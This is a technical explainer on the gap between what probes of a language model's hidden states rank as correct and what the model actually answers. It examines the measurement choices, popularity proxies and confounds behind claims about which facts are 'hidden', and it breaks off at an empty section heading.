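# Which facts show the largest gap between a language model's internal scores and its generated answers

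## What does it mean for a model to score the right answer highest and say another?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time predicting which piece is likely to come next. It also picks up facts as it learns to predict text. Most models can name the capital of France, for example, but they also make many factual mistakes. A model can answer a question wrongly even when measurements of its internal workings rank the right answer above every alternative, so a mistake doesn't always mean that the model never learned the fact. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) calls this *hidden knowledge* and defines it precisely. It is less clear which facts are most often hidden.

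### Facts, answers and internal scores

In this literature, a fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A question such as "What is the capital of France?" gives the subject and the relation, and the answer is the object. Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores facts in this form, so researchers can turn them into questions automatically.

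The model processes the question as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a *hidden state* for every token, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In *greedy decoding*, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question normally gives the same answer. Repeated runs may give many different answers under *sampling*, which picks tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities.

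The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. This generation probability, written P(a|q) for an answer a to a question q, determines how often sampling produces that answer. Researchers can also score an answer by showing it to the model with the question, asking whether it is correct, and measuring the probability of the reply "correct". This is the self-verification score, or P(True).

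A *probe* uses the hidden states instead. It is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state, which researchers train to predict whether a candidate answer is correct. They run the model on a question followed by a candidate and record the hidden state, which the probe converts into an internal score for the candidate between 0 and 1.

### A definition based on ranking

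A single answer is a poor test of what a model knows. The answer can change with the wording of the question or the decoding method, and a model that gives "NYC" when asked where the Empire State Building is should also treat "New York City" as correct. Gekhman and colleagues therefore looked at how a score orders a whole set of plausible candidates. For a question q, let Ω be the set of all pairs that consist of one correct answer a and one plausible incorrect answer ã. For a scoring method S, the knowledge score is the share of those pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

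$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[\, S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a}) \,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as 0. K for a fact is the average of this quantity over different phrasings of the question. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. A stricter measure, K\*, is 1 when K is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. It picks out the facts for which every correct wording scores higher than every wrong candidate, but one mislabelled candidate can flip it.

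The definition of hidden knowledge compares two kinds of score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores may use anything computed along the way. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts when some internal score T has a higher average K than every external score S, by more than a margin Δ:

$$\overline{K}(T) > \max_{S\ \text{external}} \overline{K}(S) + \Delta$$

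This statement describes an average over many facts. It can be true of a model with a small gap on most facts or a very large gap on a few, so we have to break the average down to find which facts are responsible.

Nobody can test every possible external score, so researchers compare internal scores with the best external score they have tried. Knowledge that they call "hidden" may therefore be visible in an external score they haven't tried. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that, on the task of checking logical conclusions, most of what a probe could read was already present in the model's output scores.

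### How the study worked

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Meta's Llama-3-8B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. They used about 1,700 test questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata triples. The questions covered four relations: who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. They chose these relations because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. A capital city is easier to guess because there are only about 200.

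For each question, the researchers generated one greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, then compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect. Because the candidates came from the model being tested, the wrong ones were mistakes it is prone to make. But the reference answer never came up for 64% of questions on average, so the researchers added it by hand. Otherwise there would often have been no correct candidate to rank, and the most deeply hidden facts would have been missed.

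The researchers scored every candidate answer in four ways. Three scores were external: the generation probability, the same probability normalised for length, and self-verification. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions, filtered to exclude the test facts. For training, they used only questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at a setting that makes unlikely answers more common. If they had labelled whatever the model produced, most wrong answers would have come from questions the model could not answer at all. The probe could then have done well by detecting unfamiliar questions, without learning to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

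The probe had a higher K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation, by an average of 40%. This is a relative figure, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Self-verification was the best external score in every case, and it explains much of Llama's small gap, because the probe's lead over the two scores based on generation was considerably larger. Llama could often confirm an answer that it was unlikely to produce.

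In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the reference answer had a generation probability below 1%. Such cases limit how much the internal score can improve answers in practice. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised that only to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the samples, the same method reached 32.0%.

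### A worked example: the Volvo B58

One question in the study was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The question seems to contain its own answer, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gekhman and colleagues reported Gemma's scores for six candidate answers, two correct and four wrong, which make 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Candidate | Correct? | Generation probability | Normalised for length | Self-verification | Probe |
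|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8 = 0.375** | **2/8 = 0.25** | **5/8 = 0.625** | **8/8 = 1** |

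"BMW" has by far the highest generation probability, and a user who sampled an answer would get it about three times in four. "Volvo" ranks below "BMW" but above the other three wrong answers, while "Volvo Buses" ranks below all four. Three of the eight pairs of correct and wrong answers are therefore in the right order, so K is 0.375.

Normalising for length replaces the product of token probabilities with their geometric mean, so that longer answers do not score lower merely for having more tokens. Here it makes the result worse, as "BMW Group" rises just above "Volvo" (0.114 to 0.110) and K falls to 0.25.

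Self-verification does better. "Volvo Buses" scores 0.980, higher than "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", but it ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count. "Volvo" scores higher than only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". That makes five of the eight pairs, so K is 0.625.

The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K and K\* are both 1. The relative gap to the best external score on this question is 60%. A perfect K requires only the right order, so the scores can still be low and close together. The highest score is 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so a yes-or-no test with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject every candidate. "Volvo" scores 0.080, just above "BMW Group" at 0.065. "Volvo Buses" was the reference answer, but it never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

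### What other studies measure instead

Gekhman and colleagues reported their results by model and by relation, but not by how well known each fact's subject was. Their method is also hard to apply because it needs a thousand samples per question, a judge to label them, and access to hidden states, which companies do not give for their closed models. Most of the evidence on popularity therefore comes from studies that use simpler methods than a probe.

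One substitute is to look further down the model's list of likely tokens. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted how often part of the right answer appears among the k highest-ranked tokens. For example, a model may name Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also give "Olympia" a high probability.

Another way to read a model's internal scores is to decode from its middle layers. The usual tool, the *logit lens*, takes the step that normally converts the last hidden state into token probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer. According to *PatchLens* (2026), this shows what information is present at that layer, which the model may not go on to use. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) used the logit lens and two trained decoders to find cases where the first token of the right answer was readable in the middle layers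 but a different token scored highest at the end.

Testing whether a model can complete a fact in its original context requires no access to the model's internals. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage from Wikipedia that stopped just before the answer. If a model usually supplied the answer, with or without a direct question at the end, they counted the fact as *encoded*. They then tested *recall* by checking whether the model stated the fact when asked a plain question without the passage.

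The last substitute is verification. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compared how well models judge a proposed answer with how well they produce one.

These measures do not all track the same thing, and the clearest example is verification. *Inside-Out* counts self-verification as an external score, so a fact that a model can confirm but not state may show no hidden knowledge, because the probe has to outperform self-verification. Davidson and colleagues count the same fact as a gap. Anyone who claims that the gap is larger for some facts therefore has to name the measure they used.

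### How researchers measure popularity

The relevant measure is presumably how often a fact appeared in the model's training text. Developers rarely publish that text, and counting facts in it takes a lot of work even when they do, so researchers use proxies.

The most common proxy is the number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used monthly page views to build PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions on entities that range from famous to obscure. The paper's reasons were that page views are easy to collect and roughly follow how much people discuss an entity online. EntityQuestions uses the number of Wikipedia hyperlinks, and *Beyond Questions* (2026) used the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) used sitelinks, the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages that link to the entity.

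All of these measures describe a single entity, so they cannot show whether anyone has written about a particular fact. A very famous person, for example, may have an obscure first employer. Ni and colleagues therefore also measured *co-occurrence*, the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both the entity in the question and a given answer. Co-occurrence with the right answer was more strongly linked to whether the model answered correctly than the popularity of either the question's entity or the right answer.

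*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) tests how well page views stand in for exposure in training. It uses the OLMo models, whose developers have released the full training data of 7.4 trillion tokens. Across 2,000 entities, page views and the number of mentions in the training data had an average rank correlation of about 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the sample included only the most and least mentioned entities, which makes a strong overall correlation easier to get. Among the least mentioned entities alone, the correlation was about 0.10. Page views can therefore separate famous entities from obscure ones but are nearly useless for ranking the obscure ones, which is a serious problem for studies of the *long tail*, the many entities and facts that are each mentioned only rarely.

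### Two explanations

The first explanation is that when a fact appears only a few times in training, the model may store it well enough to complete a familiar sentence or recognise the answer, but too weakly to produce the answer from a bare question. Calderon and colleagues argue a version of this view, that rare facts are often encoded but inaccessible.

If the gap depends on rarity, free answers should get worse much faster than recognition, completion or internal scores as facts become less common, so the gap should widen. It cannot widen indefinitely, because a model has no internal knowledge of a fact it never learned. Davidson and colleagues describe three stages. With very little exposure to a fact, a model can neither verify nor state it. With somewhat more, it can only verify it, and with plenty, it can do both. On that account, the gap should be largest for facts that are uncommon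 but not the rarest.

A simpler alternative to the rarity explanation is that models mostly lack rare facts. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, argue for this from 791,060 facts drawn from Arabic Wikipedia. Across their five models, 67 to 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language of the question. For 91 to 98% of those unknown facts, the right answer did not appear in any of eight samples. This is strong evidence that the models cannot readily state these facts, but weaker evidence that they lack them, because Gekhman and colleagues found correct answers that a probe ranked first but that did not appear in 1,000 samples. Aijaz and colleagues did train a probe, but it predicted from the question alone whether the model would know the answer and did not score candidate answers against each other.

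The second explanation is that the model has learned the fact, but a *rival answer*, a wrong answer that it prefers, has more support in the training data and crowds out the right one. Asked who directed a film, the model may name a better-known director. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) states the idea formally. Two groups of statements share some wording, but each also has distinctive wording that leads to a different answer. When the less popular group's distinctive wording fails to lead the model to the right answer, the model gives the more popular group's answer. In the Volvo example, "B58" would be the shared wording and "Volvo" the distinctive wording that should have determined the answer.

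If the gap arises because a rival answer crowds out the right one, wrong answers should tend to be more popular than the right ones or co-occur more often with the subject, and the gap should grow with the rival's strength. Weakening the rival inside the network should also bring the right answer to the top. The subject need not be obscure, since a model has more associations to confuse when the subject is well known. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that errors drawing on learned associations with the subject made up 1% of answers for the least popular subjects and 14% for the most popular.

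The Volvo B58 fits both explanations, since the bus is presumably much less written about than the BMW engine. Separating them requires cases where they predict different gaps. If two facts are equally rare but only one has a famous rival, the rarity explanation predicts similar gaps, while crowding out predicts a larger gap for the fact with the rival. The capital of Washington state is not an obscure fact, but it has Seattle as a rival, so rarity predicts little or no gap and crowding out predicts a clear one.

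## How does the way of measuring decide which facts look worst?

Researchers can compute the gap between a model's internal scores and its generated answers in several ways, and the choice can reverse the ranking of which facts look worst. Suppose a model's internal scores identify the right answer for 90% of facts about famous entities, and its generated answers are right for 60%. For obscure entities, the figures are 30% and 10%. Subtracting one percentage from the other gives a larger gap for famous entities (30 points, against 20 for obscure ones), but dividing them gives a larger gap for obscure entities (a ratio of 3, against 1.5 for famous ones).

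### Differences, ratios and failure rates

Let H be the percentage of facts for which a probe, a recognition test or some other measurement finds the right answer. Let A be the percentage that the model answers correctly when asked. There are three simple ways to compare them:

- The absolute difference, H − A, is the percentage of all facts that the model knows by this measurement but does not state.
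- The ratio, H/A, is the number of facts it knows for every fact it states.
- The failure rate among known facts, (H − A)/H, is the share of the facts it has already shown it knows that it fails to state.

The ratio and the failure rate always rank the same group as worse if every fact the model states also counts towards H, because the failure rate then equals 1 − A/H. In the example above, the failure rate is 33% for famous entities and 67% for obscure ones. The absolute difference can rank the groups differently.

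Which of the three measures is best depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to recover hidden answers needs the difference, which shows how many there are to recover. The failure rate tests the rarity explanation more directly, because that explanation is about how likely a fact is to stay unstated once the model has learned it.

Each measure also has limits that can produce a pattern on their own. When A is close to zero, the difference is roughly H, so it shrinks as H falls, even if known facts are no easier to state. When H is close to 100% in every group, the difference is roughly the model's error rate, so it is largest where the model answers worst. The ratio can't exceed 1.25 when A is 80%, but when A is near zero it has no useful limit, and a handful of questions can double it. The failure rate approaches 100% as A approaches zero, whatever the value of H, and it is unreliable when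 H is low.

The same problem affects the relative gaps in K that Gekhman and colleagues report. If the best external score has a K of 0.9, a probe can improve on it by at most 11%, but if that K is 0.5, the probe can improve on it by up to 100%. Relative gaps are also measured from zero rather than from the 0.5 that random scores would give, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as an increase of a third even though it triples the distance from chance.

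### A worked example: the top 100 tokens

Results from Tao and colleagues show how much this matters in practice. They tested nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on questions from DBpedia, a database of general facts drawn from Wikipedia, and from IMDB for films and Goodreads for books. They sorted the entities into three tiers by frequency, with the most frequent 10% in the top tier. For each question, they counted a *hit* if the right answer matched one of the model's 100 highest-scoring tokens, and they separately recorded accuracy under greedy decoding. Hits are based on the model's output scores, not its hidden states.

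The table compares the top and bottom tiers. The last three columns follow from the reported hits and accuracy.

| Model and dataset | Entities | Hits (H) | Greedy accuracy (A) | Difference | Ratio | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, DBpedia | Well known | 90.5% | 9.8% | 80.7 | 9.2 | 89% |
| | Rare | 87.1% | 5.1% | 82.0 | 17.1 | 94% |
| LLaMA3-8B, IMDB | Well known | 69.7% | 20.7% | 49.0 | 3.4 | 70% |
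| | Rare | 53.5% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 24.3 | 96% |
| LLaMA2-13B, DBpedia | Well known | 70.9% | 8.4% | 62.5 | 8.4 | 88% |
| | Rare | 63.8% | 3.2% | 60.6 | 19.9 | 95% |

For LLaMA3-8B on DBpedia, the difference barely changes from well-known to rare entities, while the ratio nearly doubles. On IMDB, the difference again changes by only about two points, but the ratio rises sevenfold, mostly because accuracy on rare films is close to zero. LLaMA2-13B answered none of the rare IMDB questions correctly, so its ratio for them is undefined. On DBpedia, its difference is slightly smaller for rare entities, but its ratio more than doubles.

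A fourth calculation makes well-known entities look worse instead. It measures how often the right answer was among a model's top 100 tokens when the model made a mistake. For LLaMA3-8B, dividing the difference by the error rate gives about 89% for well-known DBpedia entities and 86% for rare ones. On IMDB, the figures are 62% and 52%. The well-known entities have higher figures even though the model is more likely to answer correctly about them when the right answer is in its top 100 tokens.

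The difference also depends on how many of the top tokens are counted. For LLaMA3-8B on DBpedia, it is 38.5 points for well-known entities and 31.8 for rare ones with the top 5 tokens, 51.5 and 44.4 with 10, and 73.6 and 71.5 with 50. It becomes larger for rare entities only at 100 tokens. This looks like a ceiling effect. LLaMA3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and if the list included all of them, almost every fact would count as a hit. The difference would then be the error rate, which is higher for rare entities. The ratio, however, is higher for rare entities at every list length that Tao and colleagues tested.

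### What counts as a hit?

The hits are doubtful evidence of knowledge. Tao and colleagues counted a token as a match if it shared at least three consecutive characters with the right answer. By that rule, the tokens "the" and "and" both match "Netherlands". Longer answers contain more three-character sequences, so they are easier to match by accident. Even an exact match may be weak evidence when there are few possible answers. A model that simply gives country names high scores whenever a question asks for a country may well have the right one in its top 100.

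There was also no control for how often a wrong answer of the same type, such as another country, matches one of the same 100 tokens. If wrong answers matched almost as often as right ones, a hit rate of 90% would be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

Tao and colleagues argue that hits reflect real knowledge because the gap appears across several domains and hits and accuracy rank the models differently, but a loose matching rule could produce both patterns. Some of the rankings are also odd for a measure of stored facts. On well-known IMDB entities, LLaMA3-70B has fewer hits than the smaller LLaMA3-8B (56.9% to 69.7%), and on Goodreads the difference is larger (44.2% to 67.8%). The researchers conclude that larger models do not necessarily have richer memories, but the result could equally reflect how each model spreads its probability over tokens.

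Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Its text gives LLaMA3-8B a hit rate of 57.9% on DBpedia with five tokens, but its detailed results give 48.3% for the most frequent entities and lower rates for the others. It also reports a hit rate of 17.2% with a single token, well above the greedy accuracy of 9.8% for well-known entities. Greedy decoding starts with that same token, so many of these hits probably came from answers that were wrong.

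A simple calculation shows how much accidental matches could matter. Let t be the true share of facts that the model knows, and let c be the chance of a hit on a fact that it does not know. If known facts always produce hits, then:

$$H = t + (1-t)\,c \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{H-c}{1-c}$$

If c is 50%, 81.0% of the DBpedia facts about well-known entities and 74.2% of those about rare ones would count as known for LLaMA3-8B. Subtracting accuracy leaves 71.2 and 69.1 points, so the difference is now larger for well-known entities. Any c above about 28% reverses the original order, assuming c is the same in both tiers. The order of the ratios reverses only if c exceeds about 83%, but c is unknown without a control.

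Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general version of this correction for probes. The floor is the best score that some simple set of inputs can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. What matters is how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg tested this with small models that learned to combine the results of simulated studies. On data unlike the training data, a probe's score for one quantity that the task required fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about that quantity. The probe covered 78% of the distance between floor and ceiling on the original data and 82% on the new data, so its lower raw score doesn't show that the model's internal representation got worse. Well-known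 and rare entities may also have different floors and ceilings, so comparing their raw scores could be misleading.

### Permission to say "unsure"

The wording of the prompt can also widen the gap by lowering the number of right answers. Tao and colleagues told the models to answer "unsure" if they did not know, and gave an example with an invented country. With this prompt, more than half of LLaMA3-8B's responses on DBpedia were uninformative in every tier, meaning the model answered "unsure", gave an empty reply or repeated itself. The share rose as entities became rarer.

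To see what these responses concealed, the researchers removed uninformative tokens from the model's list of likely tokens: those that began with "uns", those shorter than three characters, and common words such as articles. They then added the most likely remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue.

| Model, on DBpedia | Entities | Accuracy with "unsure" allowed | Accuracy after filtering | Gain in points |
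|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | Well known | 9.8% | 13.6% | 3.8 |
| | Middle tier | 7.3% | 10.5% | 3.2 |
| | Rare | 5.1% | 7.6% | 2.5 |
| LLaMA3-70B | Well known | 11.2% | 23.0% | 11.8 |
| | Middle tier | 8.7% | 18.1% | 9.4 |
| | Rare | 6.0% | 12.7% | 6.7 |

Accuracy rose by more points for well-known entities, but rare entities gained slightly more relative to their original accuracy: 49% against 39% for LLaMA3-8B, and 112% against 105% for LLaMA3-70B. The effect also varies widely by model, as Mistral-7B gained less than half a point in each tier.

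For LLaMA3-70B, filtering roughly halved the ratio of hits to right answers, from 8.2 to 4.0 for well-known entities and from 14.7 to 6.9 for rare ones, so much of the apparent gap came from the option to decline. But filtering did not reveal much confident knowledge. LLaMA3-8B gained only 3.8 points on well-known entities, although more than half its responses had been uninformative. Fewer than one in ten of those responses became right answers, and some of these may have been lucky guesses.

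The language of a question can have a similar effect. Aijaz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 51.5% of questions about facts it did not know when they asked in Arabic, but 5.0% when they asked in English. Researchers who compare the two languages without checking refusal rates could mistake a difference in how often the model declines to answer for a difference in what it knows.

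Such caution affects rankings of candidate answers less. If the option to decline lowers every candidate's probability by the same proportion, the candidates' order and K stay the same.

Yes-or-no questions have a related problem, because a model may rank answers well but put the boundary between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place. Villuri and colleagues asked a small model whether 1,200 proposed conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. However, how much higher it scored "yes" than "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

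The probe seems to reveal a great deal of hidden knowledge when compared with the model's answers, but it adds less than 0.08 when compared with the margin. Moving the boundary between "yes" and "no" was enough to raise the model's accuracy to 81%. These were logic problems, but a study of facts would also overstate hidden knowledge if it compared a probe's ranking with a model's yes-or-no answers.

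### Does an internal score track truth or familiarity?

A probe may predict which answers are correct without detecting whether they are true. Models are more accurate on questions about entities that appeared often in their training data, so a probe that detects familiar entities can predict correctness well.

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) used a probe called KEEN to predict how accurately a model will answer questions about an entity from the model's hidden states for the entity's name. They gave each model the text "This document describes" followed by the name. They took the hidden states at the end of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the network, then rescaled and averaged them. KEEN converts a weighted sum of the resulting numbers into a score between 0 and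 1.

The researchers trained and tested KEEN on separate groups of entities, drawn from 3,472 in PopQA, with about five questions for each. Across six models, KEEN's scores had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the share of questions about an entity that the model answered correctly. The correlation for Wikipedia page views was only 0.25 to 0.32. KEEN also did better than the logarithm of page views.

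KEEN gives each subject a single score without using a question or an answer. Pythia-12B, one of the models, correctly answered about two thirds of 12 questions about George Washington, but KEEN's score for Washington cannot show which answers were right. A single score per subject is useful for deciding when a model needs to look something up, but KEEN also shows that hidden states contain information about familiarity that could be mistaken for information about truth.

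*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a 2026 paper on a family of Polish language models, found that a probe separated famous from obscure real athletes almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 to 1.000 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The number of tokens in a name was a much weaker guide, so unusual spellings alone don't explain the result.

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about familiar entities and 10% of questions about unfamiliar ones, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only whether an entity is familiar could label every answer about a familiar entity "correct" and every other answer "incorrect", and it would be right 90% of the time. But it would give the same score to every candidate answer to a given question, and since ties count as zero, its K would be 0.

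Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question because success in judging single statements could come from the model's uncertainty, and because recognising one answer as wrong does not require knowing the right one.

### Familiar answers can still mislead a probe

Ranking the answers to one question removes the familiarity of the question's entity, but not that of the answers. To see why, imagine that an internal score for question q and answer a is the sum of three parts:

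$$S(q,a) = f(q) + g(a) + h(q,a)$$

Here f is the familiarity of the question's entity, g is the familiarity of the candidate answer, and h is how well the two fit together. Only h represents knowledge of the fact. When we compare a correct answer a with a wrong answer ã, f appears on both sides and cancels out:

$$S(q,a) - S(q,\tilde{a}) = \big[g(a) - g(\tilde{a})\big] + \big[h(q,a) - h(q,\tilde{a})\big]$$

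The answers still differ in familiarity. A probe can get a high K by scoring familiar names higher if correct answers tend to be more familiar than wrong ones, or by scoring them lower if wrong answers tend to be more familiar, as crowding out predicts. In the Volvo example, a rule that lowers the score of the most famous company would help without any knowledge of buses.

Villuri and colleagues ran a control of this kind on their logic problems. They removed the premises, so that the model received only the proposed conclusion, and trained a new probe. The new probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were present, so much of the original probe's success came from the conclusions themselves. When a valid conclusion and its false counterpart used the same words in different roles, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the probe with premises reached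 0.915. The equivalent control for facts would give the model a candidate answer without the question.

### Training probes on known questions

The choice of training examples also affects what a probe learns. Gekhman and colleagues divide the examples into four groups by whether the model knows the answer and whether the candidate answer is correct.

| | The model knows the answer | The model does not know the answer |
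|---|---|---|
| **Correct candidate** | A | C |
| **Wrong candidate** | B | D |

Many earlier studies labelled whatever answers the model gave. This produces mostly groups A and D, so a probe can succeed merely by detecting questions the model cannot answer.

Other studies pair the reference answer with an invented wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues object that the model usually assigns invented answers a low probability, so the probe may learn to detect likelihood rather than correctness. Questions the model cannot answer cause another problem, because group C then trains the probe to label an answer correct even though the hidden state may contain no evidence that it is.

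Gekhman and colleagues trained only on A and B. The model has the knowledge to answer the question in each pair, so the probe must use something else to tell the candidates apart. This argument is persuasive, but they did not test whether the other methods produce worse probes. They also treated a correct greedy answer as proof of knowledge, although some correct answers may be guesses.

Training the probe on known questions may also affect comparisons between well-known and rare facts. Models are more accurate on popular entities, so these entities probably appear more often in the training questions than in the test questions. If hidden states encode correctness differently for rare entities, the probe will score answers about them less accurately, and the measured gap for rare facts will be too small.

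Another concern is that the probe may learn which answer the model prefers. In Gekhman and colleagues' training pairs, the correct answer was also the model's greedy answer, so correctness and preference almost always agreed. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to give the higher score to whichever one the model preferred. Although the probes received no information about which answers were correct, they ranked the right answer first on 70 to 83% of new multiple-choice science questions, depending on the model. Choosing the answer with the highest average token log-probability was correct only 50 to 65% of the time.

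Yu and colleagues also trained probes in the ordinary way on correct and wrong answers, but chose pairs in which the model preferred the wrong answer. Those probes did worse than the log-probability baseline in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. A probe that beats such a baseline may therefore measure the model's preferences more accurately rather than measure truth.

This cannot fully explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because their probe sometimes ranked first an answer that the model almost never generated, such as "Volvo Buses". But a model can prefer one answer when generating and another when choosing from a list, and the probe may partly track the second preference. The risk is greatest when the model prefers a strong rival to the correct answer, and the training questions exclude such cases by design.

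### Comparing probes with popularity alone

A popularity-only baseline would help show how much of an internal score reflects familiarity. Researchers would score each candidate answer using only its page views, or how often it appears with the question's entity, and then compute K as usual. They should train a small classifier on the probe's training pairs to learn whether popularity counts for or against an answer. If the baseline's K came close to the probe's, the probe's success would be weak evidence that the model knows the facts. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe only with scores based on the model's output.

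*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* provides the closest test on factual questions, comparing right and wrong answers across different questions. The researchers sorted the wrong answers into two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If blocking it changed the model's output more than it did on average for correct answers, they concluded that the mistake drew on something the model had learned about the subject. Otherwise, they treated the mistake as closer to a guess.

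| LLaMA-3-8B: telling correct answers from | Best probe (AUC) | Subject's page views alone (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes unconnected with the subject | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Mistakes based on associations with the subject | 0.69 | 0.48 |

For mistakes unconnected with the subject, page views achieve about 86% of the probe's advantage over chance. For mistakes based on associations, page views are useless and the probe is only moderately successful. Results for Mistral-7B were similar. The probe detects more than the subject's popularity, but it is weakest on the mistakes most likely to be caused by a rival answer. But these probes were trained on the models' own right and wrong answers, the method that Gekhman and colleagues warn against.

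Aijaz and colleagues obtained a very different result with the facts from Arabic Wikipedia. Their probe used only the question and separated known from unknown facts with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95, while popularity alone, measured by page views, reached at most 0.60. The comparison left out facts that the models answered correctly only some of the time. This made the probe's task easier, but it does not explain why page views separated the facts so poorly.

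Page views may be a poor measure of familiarity. They barely track how often the training data mentions the most obscure entities, while a hidden state could reflect that exposure directly. KEEN also predicts accuracy far better than page views do, without using any answer. Beating page views is therefore not enough to show that a probe detects truth. For models with public training data, counts of how often each entity and fact appeared would be a much stricter baseline.

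*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether models choose the more famous of two scientists, measuring fame by the length, views and external links of each scientist's page. In several settings, the model picked the more famous scientist less than half the time on questions where its beliefs about the two did not settle the choice. This suggests that fame does not decide every such error, but the test did not examine the model's hidden states. None of these studies ranks the candidate answers to a factual question by popularity alone and compares the result with a probe's, so we still don't know how much of Gekhman and colleagues' gap comes from familiar or unfamiliar answers.

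## Is the gap larger for rarely mentioned entities?

Language models answer fewer questions correctly about obscure entities than about famous ones. For several years, researchers mostly took this to mean that the models had never learned the facts they got wrong. *When Not to Trust Language Models* tested ten models on PopQA and found that accuracy rose with the popularity of the question's subject for almost every relation. The correlation was about 0.1 for one of the smallest models and 0.4 for the strongest, a version of GPT-3. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly and GPT-3 answered 19%. Larger models improved mainly on popular entities, so the paper concluded that scaling would do little to improve accuracy on obscure ones.

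In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how common a fact is by counting training documents rather than page views. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a model with public training data, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000. People who could read the relevant text did best on the rarer questions, so those questions were not harder in themselves.

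The researchers then tested whether the documents caused the right answers. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on questions with few, which both models mostly got wrong.

Both studies measured only free-form answers, so they could not distinguish facts a model never learned from facts it learned but did not state. The retraining experiment has the same limit. It shows that documents help a model state a fact, but a model might still learn a fact from a few documents and not state it when asked a plain question.

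The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) attributes most of the loss of rare knowledge to training. It also describes a loss during generation, when sampling software discards unlikely tokens and the right answer to a rare question is among them. Such discarding can't explain errors under greedy decoding, where the model's most probable token is already wrong.

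### How much models volunteer about obscure entities

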